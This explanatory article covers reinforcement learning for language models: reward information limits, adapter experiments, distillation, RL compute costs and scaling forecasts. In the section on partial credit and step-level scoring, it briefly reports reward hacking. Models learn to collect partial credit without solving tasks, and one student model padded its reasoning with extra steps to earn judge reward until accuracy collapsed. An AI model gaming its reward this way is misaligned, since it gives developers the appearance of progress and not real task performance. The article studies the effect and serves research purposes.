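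If rewards provide so little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to store what a model learns from RL. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter, whose size depends on its "rank". They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of reward. Training a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters, even though the adapter has only 3 million. In next-token training on large datasets, by contrast, small adapters fell behind full training once they reached their capacity.

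Each rollout changes the parameters in some direction, multiplied by a weight. The model can compute the direction, which has billions of coordinates, without the score, so only the weight contains information about whether the attempt was good. Schulman and colleagues stress that this limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. An algorithm that also learned to predict how its environment responds could learn much more from each rollout.

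In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an adapter of just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, on top of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on worked solutions, reached only 83% with an adapter of the same size. The RL run used about 90,000 rollouts, so its rewards could have contained up to 90,000 bits, but the adapter can hold only 208 bits.

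A gain that fits into 26 bytes probably isn't new mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and learned a style, such as writing longer answers. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because the paper also quotes an evaluation in which the untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K. On six mathematics tests, including some harder than GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training the whole model raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

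These results fit the information argument but don't prove it. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Gernitis reasoned that if information determines how large an adapter has to be, richer rewards should require larger adapters. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with one score per rollout, per reasoning step, or per token, and a rank-1 adapter matched full training in all three cases. Gernitis concluded that RL slightly adjusts skills the model already has, so the amount of information in the reward doesn't determine the adapter size needed. However, each run had only 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, so even a score on every token may not have provided enough information to fill the smallest adapter.

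### Why a bit of reward can be worth more

Every bit of reward is about the task, whereas most bits in a text are about something else, such as which of two synonyms the writer chose. Next-token training has to learn them all. Suppose a human solution to the remainder problem begins "Let us first observe that". Supervised fine-tuning makes those words more probable, although they don't help find the answer. In RL, correct and wrong rollouts would begin this way about equally often, so the increases and decreases in the words' probability would roughly cancel. A step that appears mainly in correct rollouts would keep gaining probability.

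Morris and colleagues offer this hypothesis to explain why RL works with so few trained parameters. It could also explain why RL often works in few steps. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model that already had strong supervised training got most of its gain from RL within 50 steps, a tenth of the usual number, with the learning rate raised fivefold. But the step count understates how much data RL uses. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts, so 50 such steps would take 25,600 rollouts, or 256 million tokens at 10,000 tokens each.

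Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the difference in bits. They trained the same kind of adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and both reached about 95% accuracy. They then compared how well each model predicted its training answers with how well it predicted similar answers it hadn't seen. After subtracting the same gap in control models trained on other additions, they estimated that the supervised model had stored 193 bits specific to its training examples and the GRPO model had stored 57, less than a third as much.

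RL's changes to a model also seem more concentrated than those from supervised fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), randomly discarding part of the changes from RL clearly hurt performance, while discarding part of the changes from supervised fine-tuning made little difference.

Ignoring detail is a drawback when the model needs to learn that detail. Tan and colleagues also planted secret codes in a second set of training examples, with questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" and the answer "49". A model trained with supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while one trained with GRPO stored none. When a code appeared 64 times in the training set, the GRPO model made 1,536 guesses and was right at most 10 times. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly. RL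 on a pass-or-fail score can't teach a fact that the model never guesses. The model can still memorize answers it often gives, despite the limit of 1 bit per reward, because rewarding such a rollout reinforces the whole answer.

This limits how far RL can replace text, because text is where models get most of their facts. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu and colleagues used next-token training to teach a model the contents of their company's internal documents, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 43%. They write that RL shapes behavior but can't teach new knowledge well.

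RL still needs a strong pretrained model, even though reward bits are valuable. Learning a language or the whole of chemistry takes far more bits than rewards can supply. RL works when the pretrained model is already close to what the developer wants, so that a few relevant bits are enough. Mid-training helps by raising the pass rate at the start of RL.

How far the signal-and-noise explanation holds for large models is still conjecture. Tan and colleagues tested a model with half a billion parameters on two synthetic tasks, and Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Ord guesses instead that RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills deeply at the expense of breadth.

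### Getting more from each rollout

A pass-or-fail score limits each rollout to 1 bit, but a score with more possible values can raise that limit. A program that passes 7 of 10 tests could earn 0.7 instead of 0. With 11 possible scores, the limit becomes log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could in theory provide 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Partial credit also helps when every attempt fails, because the scores can still differ.

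A model given partial credit may learn to collect it without solving the task. In the experiment with hidden numbers, rewarding guesses for being close made learning much slower. The networks took 7,004 attempts to learn one of 10 numbers, compared with 19 under the pass-or-fail reward. With 100 numbers, they hadn't succeeded after 10,000 attempts.

Developers can also score each reasoning step, usually with a separate model that judges whether the solution is on track. When Gernitis tried this, accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 48% and then fell to zero. The student model had learned to earn more reward by writing more steps, until it reached its length limit before giving an answer. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, accuracy rose to 52% and stayed there. The setup was partly to blame because it treated every new line as a step and added up the rewards, so answers with many lines caused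 very large updates. The judge also never saw the correct answer, and a model can keep adding plausible steps indefinitely.

A value function takes an unfinished rollout and estimates how likely the model is to succeed. Changes in this estimate show which tokens helped. In the remainder problem, the chance of success might be 25% at the start and 75% once the model has written that 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. That line should get a credit of 0.5, and copying out the final answer should get almost none. Tripling the chance of success corresponds to log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits.

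*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that an ideal value function credits each token for its progress in this way. It also shows that similar credit emerges from GRPO's group averages, although every token in a rollout gets the same weight. Over many rollouts, useful steps appear more often in the successful ones. A good value function could find these steps with fewer rollouts, but the developer has to train it. GRPO avoids that work by using the group's mean score instead.

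Many environments produce more information than a score. When a program crashes, the computer reports the type of error and the line where it happened. GRPO reduces this to a reward of zero. As *STRIDE* (2026) points out, rollouts with different errors then get the same reward, which can't show where or why each one went wrong.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) train a model using the error message from its failed solution. The model writes a solution and runs it. The same model then gets the error message in its prompt and recalculates the probability of every token in the original solution. Training lowers the probability of tokens that became less likely once the model saw the error, and raises the probability of those that became more likely. This takes little extra compute because the model doesn't have to write anything new.

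On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts. On science questions and tool use, where the environment gave only a score, Hübotter and colleagues used the model's successful rollouts as feedback on its failed ones. Average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology and, for one of the two models, in tool use.

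The method can also learn before the first success, which GRPO can't do. Hübotter and colleagues tried it on programming problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. It needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model makes an attempt, reads a critique and tries again. Training then teaches the model to give the improved answer on its first attempt.

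### Learning from a teacher's score on every token

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher", usually a stronger model. Normally the student imitates the teacher's rollouts, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which the teacher rarely makes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollouts and the teacher scores every token.

Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the score is log₂(0.06/0.6), or about −3.3, so training makes the token less probable. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero. A 10,000-token rollout therefore gets 10,000 scores instead of one. The teacher only has to compute probabilities for tokens the student has already written, which is much faster than generating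 them. Training can also use unfinished rollouts, because scoring doesn't require a final answer.

On-policy distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Lu and colleagues cite figures from Qwen3's developers, who found that RL took 17,920 GPU hours to bring a model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In their own test, Lu and colleagues used distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. They estimate that imitating more of a teacher's rollouts would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the developer already had the rollouts. That estimate extrapolates the imitation results from 400,000 to 2 million prompts.

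They also compared RL and distillation on the same skill. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. RL had taken 70 steps, and the copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10, with 50 to 100 times less compute. Compute fell by a larger factor than the number of steps because distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

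On-policy distillation can also work with very little human-made material. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single mathematics problem. The student wrote 5,120 rollouts on it and came close to the teacher's AIME score. A model trained with RL on the same problem many times often memorizes the answer, but here the student could learn from the teacher's grade for every token.

None of these comparisons includes the compute used to train the teacher. RL had to find a good strategy by trial and error before distillation could pass it on, and Lu and colleagues think most of RL's compute goes to this search. A developer whose model is already the strongest available has no better teacher to use. Distillation also trains the student to resemble its teacher rather than to be right. In Gernitis's experiment, distillation from a much stronger teacher brought accuracy to only 43%, compared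 with 52% from a pass-or-fail reward.

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, therefore recommend that when problems with checkable answers are scarce, developers use them for RL on a model strong enough to discover better solutions. Developers can then use dense scores from that model to teach other models what it has learned.

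## What RL costs in compute and what more compute buys

A developer with no stronger model to teach its own has to spend compute on RL's trial and error. RL needs only about a third more arithmetic per token than pretraining, but in practice it takes much longer on the same chips. More RL compute improves models, often predictably, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. Researchers disagree about how large that multiple is.

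### Where the time goes in an RL step

Most of the time in an RL step goes into generating the rollouts. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed each stage while training Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using 32 GPUs. Before each update, their system recalculates the probability of every token in the rollouts, which the update formula requires. The FLOP column below uses the standard estimates.

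| Stage | FLOP per parameter per token | Seconds per step | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2 | 133.6 | 72% |
| Recalculating probabilities | 2 | 17.9 | 10% |
| Updating the parameters | 6 | 31.4 | 17% |
| Loading data and copying parameters | almost none | 2.4 | 1% |

Generation required a fifth of the arithmetic but took almost three quarters of the time. The update required three times as much arithmetic as generation but took less than a quarter of generation's time, so the chips performed about 13 times as many operations per second during the update.

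The difference arises because training can process all the tokens of a finished rollout at once, while generation has to produce them one at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does very little arithmetic with them. Generating many rollouts in parallel lets the chip do more arithmetic per read, but only while there are many rollouts left to generate.

Rollouts vary greatly in length, and a few long ones can delay a whole step. In one run described in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of the requests finished within 30 seconds, but the last 1% extended the generation stage to about 88 seconds. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 ran on 16 GPUs with 256 rollouts per step, eight or fewer were still running for 30% to 80% of the generation time, all of them longer than 40,000 tokens. The problem grows as developers allow longer answers. *Accelerating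 Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) found that generation took 64% to 82% of each step, with the higher shares at higher length limits.

Scoring takes almost no compute when a program compares a final answer with the correct one, but it takes more when another model acts as the judge. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the model family of the same name, describes dedicating 32 GPUs to running the judge throughout each RL stage.

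In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate and RL uses 5% to 20%. They chose these ranges to estimate costs and did not measure them, and their appendix instead gives 1% to 10% for RL. The *Thomson* report shows a comparable drop, from an estimated 85% in continued pretraining to 35% and 56% in two RL stages, although it probably defines utilization differently.

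If pretraining runs at 25% utilization and RL at 10%, each FLOP of RL takes 2.5 times as much GPU time as a FLOP of pretraining. In the invented example of two teams with the same ten-point gain, RL used about 43 times as much compute as imitation, so at these rates it would take more than 100 times as much GPU time.

Developers can recover some of the lost time by generating rollouts and training the model simultaneously on separate chips. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically used 80 GPUs, 64 to write rollouts and 16 to update the model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, describes a system that can replace the model's parameters in the middle of a rollout. Overlapping the two steps means training on text from slightly older versions of the model, which can make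 training less stable. But *TAILROLL* (2026) found that the chips writing rollouts were idle just as much when training ran asynchronously.

Another remedy is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. In Iso and colleagues' test, this cut generation time from 133.6 to 87.0 seconds per step and left the accuracy curve almost unchanged. The whole step was only 1.35 times faster, because the other stages took as long as before.

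### RL's share of training compute

The first reasoning models used much less compute for RL than for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the RL run for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That percentage seems to be based on GPU-hours, so it would probably be even lower in FLOP.

The share then rose quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord describes a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 in which RL compute had roughly caught up with pretraining compute. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

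Cursor used more compute on post-training its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* says the model went through 20 times as much RL as Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, a post on a developer site, reports that Cursor's launch graphic for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, shows about 85% of total compute going to Cursor's own additional training. That would be nearly six times the compute used for the base model, though it includes further next-token training as well as RL.

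These shares are a poor guide to how a frontier developer should divide its budget. Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Cursor did not have to pay for the pretraining. The base model also took fairly little compute to pretrain by frontier standards, which made it easier for later training to exceed that amount. Kimi K2, an earlier model with the same number of active parameters, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the compute rule, a third as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

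Training runs are also only part of a developer's compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. Experiments and synthetic data account for much of the rest, and some of that work may involve RL.

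### A curve with a ceiling

Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues gave developers formulas for predicting what more pretraining would achieve. For RL, Khatri and colleagues propose an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

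Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 5,000 GPU-hours:

| RL compute in GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.237 | |
| 5,000 | 0.405 | 0.168 |
| 50,000 | 0.573 | 0.168 |
| 500,000 | 0.606 | 0.033 |

In this table, the first two tenfold increases in compute add nearly 17 percentage points each, but the third adds 3. Someone who saw only the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours might expect the next tenfold increase to add another 17.

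Halving C_mid would let the model reach each of these pass rates with half the compute. Raising B to 2 would concentrate most of the gain in a narrower range of compute, and the model would reach 0.606 at 50,000 GPU-hours. Neither change affects the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.52 instead of 0.61, the model would reach only 0.517 after 500,000 GPU-hours, less than the original model achieved with a tenth of the compute. A developer who compares methods in short runs may therefore pick one that learns quickly but has a low ceiling.

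Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test the formula and compare training methods. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and the longer runs reused the problems many times. The researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run out of their fits because that part usually didn't follow the curve well.

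Their longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The formula, fitted to the first 50,000, predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rates in the second half stayed close to the predicted curve. A power law, the usual type of formula in pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the measured pass rate was leveling off near 0.65. The S-shaped formula also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, whose results at 45,000 GPU-hours the team predicted from the first 16,000.

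These were good forecasts, but only over a twofold or threefold increase in compute. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. They also measured success on problems similar to the training problems, so a model could approach its ceiling on those and still have room to improve with different tasks.

### What raises the ceiling

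The comparisons between training methods show that some changes raise the ceiling and others mostly affect how fast the model approaches it:

| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer update formulas (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| Dropping problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
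| Rollouts limited to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems per batch | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing rollouts continuously while training runs | Faster learning, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of rescaling the weights on rollouts | Little difference |
| More rollouts per problem, with fewer problems per batch | Little difference |

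The arithmetic fix matters because developers generate rollouts with one program and train on them with another. The two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update formula treats that difference as a change in the model.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Undoing a choice mainly reduced speed. In most cases it barely moved the ceiling, even when they went back to the older update formula. So a change that greatly improves a weak recipe may add little to a strong one. More precise arithmetic, for example, hardly helped the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL but clearly helped Llama 4 Scout.

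Model size had an especially large effect. Llama 4 Scout passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This gives developers who are short of text a reason to keep investing in pretraining even when RL is the main source of improvement.

### Straight lines and failed forecasts

In the middle of an S-shaped curve, performance plotted against the logarithm of compute looks almost like a straight line. Many researchers therefore use a simpler formula:

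R = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope, and C_ref is the amount of compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The line rises without limit, but no model can score above 100%, so the line must eventually stop matching real scores.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both formulas on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming tasks. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, by which point total compute had nearly doubled.

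Neither formula fit better in both cases. The model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, but the one also trained on programming began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for programming and planning tests. Khatri and colleagues had tested only on problems like those used in training, so their success may not extend to other skills. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of how RL shifts a language model between strategies, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range of compute.

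A close fit can still give a useless estimate of the ceiling. For the mathematics-only model, the S-shaped formula matched the scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, reasonably well up to step 200. But it put the ceiling at 100%, when the model had reached 35%, and the halfway point beyond a million GPU-hours. For the other model, the estimated ceiling on the same test was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38% when they counted training steps. The runs were too short to show where the curve would flatten.

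The slopes also varied. On the 2024 AIME, the fitted lines rise about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute for the mathematics-only model and about 22 points for the model also trained on programming. A modest change in the training tasks had a large effect on the gain from extra compute, even on a mathematics test.

### More pretraining makes RL more productive

A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this choice with chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on records of human games, taught them a reasoning format, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model found every correct move and 0 otherwise. Their scaling analysis covered 36 combinations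 of pretraining and RL.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during RL. The researchers found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Cursor reports a similar result for programming. It gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of further training on code, then put each version through an identical RL run. The versions with a lower loss before RL had a higher reward after it.

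For models with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A formula fitted to all the chess runs gave a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. RL achieved little on a weak model, so with a small budget it was better to improve the pretrained model first. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less, so the best share for RL increased.

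These percentages come from tiny models playing chess and may not apply to frontier models. They are also shares of FLOP, and RL's share of GPU time would be higher. But the interaction between the two kinds of training matters for the data wall, because if more text makes RL improve faster, a shortage of text leaves a developer with both a weaker starting model and slower gains from RL.

### Ord's estimate

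Ord makes the best-known case that RL uses extra compute poorly. He compares two ways of improving a reasoning model: using more compute for RL during training, and letting the finished model think longer about each question, which is called inference scaling.

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs that plot accuracy on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with about 100 times as much RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with about 100 times as much inference compute.

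Ord reads the RL line as half as steep as the inference line. Gaining the same 60 points through RL therefore takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. Calculating directly from the graph readings gives a somewhat smaller figure. RL gained 33 points from two tenfold increases, so 60 points would take about 3.6 of them, or 4,300 times the compute.

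Three further comparisons fit the estimate. In a graph from the launch of o3, accuracy on an AIME benchmark rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. If increasing RL is half as effective as increasing thinking, ten times as much RL should have the same effect as about 3.2 times (√10) as much thinking. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens on two other tests, but this supports the estimate only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which Ord infers from the estimate itself.

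Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match a jump from one GPT generation to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each jump took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that this is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, so matching a jump would take six, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

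This second estimate is much weaker. One of the two studies concerned board games, and Ord calls the result an educated guess. The estimate also applies a ratio from a few mathematics and programming tests to general ability. Because the ratio multiplies the number of tenfold increases, a small error in it changes the estimate greatly. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the estimate would be about 32,000.

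Ord connects the result to the tiny amount of information in each reward, but this low information content can't explain it alone. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its line on a logarithmic scale would lie further to the right but rise just as steeply. For the line to be flatter, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on.

Longer rollouts could have that effect. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, 100 times the compute produces only about 10 times as many rollouts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, rollouts grew longer during training, which increased the GPU time per step.

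### Why RL was cheap while it was small

A huge relative increase in RL compute costs little if RL began as a tiny part of training. Let pretraining cost 1 unit and RL cost r units, for a total of 1 + r. Ten times as much RL raises the total to 1 + 10r:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
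| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost as fast as RL does. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about half a million even if RL started level with pretraining, which no developer could afford. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which further gains would no longer be cheap.

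Ord thought progress would then depend mainly on longer thinking. That would change the economics, because a developer pays for training once but pays for thinking every time someone uses the model. He thinks the ability to use long chains of reasoning may be RL's most important contribution. When Anthropic turned a base model into the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7, the new model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and Ord attributes most of its improvement to those extra tokens.

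### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's February 2026 response, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that longer thinking is often a cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it adds that RL also lets models do tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have made possible before. Those tasks often need long outputs, so they are expensive at first.

Epoch AI questions how reliable the 10,000-fold figure is. Ord measured slopes from a few points on graphs whose details OpenAI has not published, and such slopes often depend on choices that outsiders can't see. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

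Better algorithms could make performance rise faster with each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI points to a graph by Khatri and colleagues in which ScaleRL improves more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. If the slope doubled, a gain that needed 10,000 times the compute would need only 100 times, because it would take two tenfold increases instead of four.

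Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI notes that tests may overstate the decline in cost, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other work.

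### What later results show

Later results support Ord's view that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that its model's success rate on training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that the model also improved smoothly on tasks it had not trained on. The slopes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments are close to Ord's. On the 2024 AIME, their two models gained about 13 and 22 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 16 in OpenAI's graph for o1.

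With the same two slopes, a gain of 60 points would take about 550 times the compute at 22 points per tenfold increase, but about 40,000 times at 13 points. The two training runs differed only in the 5,000 programming tasks, so Epoch AI was right to doubt that 10,000 is a stable property of RL. The model with the steeper slope also began to level off sooner, so rapid early gains don't guarantee a high maximum score.

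RL can make reasoning shorter as well as longer if the developer penalizes length, which somewhat qualifies Ord's claim that RL helps mainly through longer thinking. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning during RL. On some tests, including the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

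Epoch AI's point about falling prices is well supported, but it addresses only part of Ord's concern, because each new frontier model still starts out expensive even though the price of a given ability falls quickly. Cheaper inference does lower the cost of RL, since most of an RL step is the same token-by-token generation. The calculation that multiplies total compute by 5.5 holds the cost per FLOP fixed, so it leaves out these savings.

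That calculation is still the strongest part of Ord's argument, because it doesn't depend on any slope. Developers have nevertheless continued past parity. Cursor found that Composer 1.5 kept improving on its internal programming test as RL compute grew 20-fold, but it published no slope to compare with Ord's. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor announces that its next model will be larger and trained from scratch, with ten times more total compute. If pretraining grows along with RL, RL's share of compute need not rise much further.

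Cursor needed more training tasks as well as more compute for Composer 2.5. During RL, the model began to solve most of its training problems and could then learn little more from them. Cursor kept selecting and creating harder tasks as the run went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

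## How much human-made material RL needs

Cursor had to keep finding harder tasks for Composer 2.5, so RL uses up material too, though much less than pretraining. One mathematics problem with a known answer can support hundreds of rollouts, and in some experiments training on a single problem produced almost the whole gain. But those experiments mostly brought out skills the model already had. Outside mathematics, tasks with reliable checkers take far more work to make, and for some skills nobody knows how to make them.

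### Hundreds of rollouts from one problem

Khatri and colleagues trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Their longest run lasted 7,400 steps. The paper gives its batch size as 2,048 "prompts", but it counts its other batches in rollouts and describes its larger batches as about 2.5 times the usual 768. Each step therefore almost certainly covered 128 problems with 16 rollouts each, which gives:

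- 7,400 × 128 ≈ 947,000 visits to a problem, or about 18 passes through the set
- 7,400 × 2,048 ≈ 15.2 million rollouts, or about 290 per problem

The figure of 290 is an average, and harder problems got more rollouts because the recipe dropped problems that had become easy. R1-Zero made only about 26 rollouts per question.

If a problem averages 100 tokens and a rollout averages 7,000 (half the maximum), people supplied about 5 million tokens for this run and the model wrote about 100 billion. Before RL, Khatri and colleagues also trained the model on about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning, in roughly four passes over 8 billion tokens. Other models probably wrote most of that reasoning.

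Repeating problems does little harm up to a point. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, reducing the number of distinct problems while keeping the total number of problem visits, including repeats, fixed. Repeating each problem up to 25 times barely changed the results, but at 100 times the models overfitted. A run with 50,000 visits would therefore do about as well with 2,000 distinct problems as with 50,000. Larger models learned more from the same problems, although this advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters.

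*Prompt replay* tested a more selective kind of reuse, in which problems of medium difficulty came up more often. It reports faster gains at first, but with heavy reuse the models leveled off sooner and ended up no better than models trained in the ordinary way.

Commercial developers seem to prefer fresh tasks. According to Mechanize, which sells RL tasks and so benefits from this preference, developers typically use each task perhaps a couple of times in a run. At 64 rollouts per use, two uses still produce 128 rollouts, about five times as many as each question got in R1-Zero's training.

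### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, took repetition to the extreme. They filled every training batch with 128 copies of one problem and generated 8 rollouts for each copy. They then compared the result with ordinary RL on 1,209 problems, using the average score on six mathematics tests:

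| Model | Before RL | RL on one problem | RL on 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

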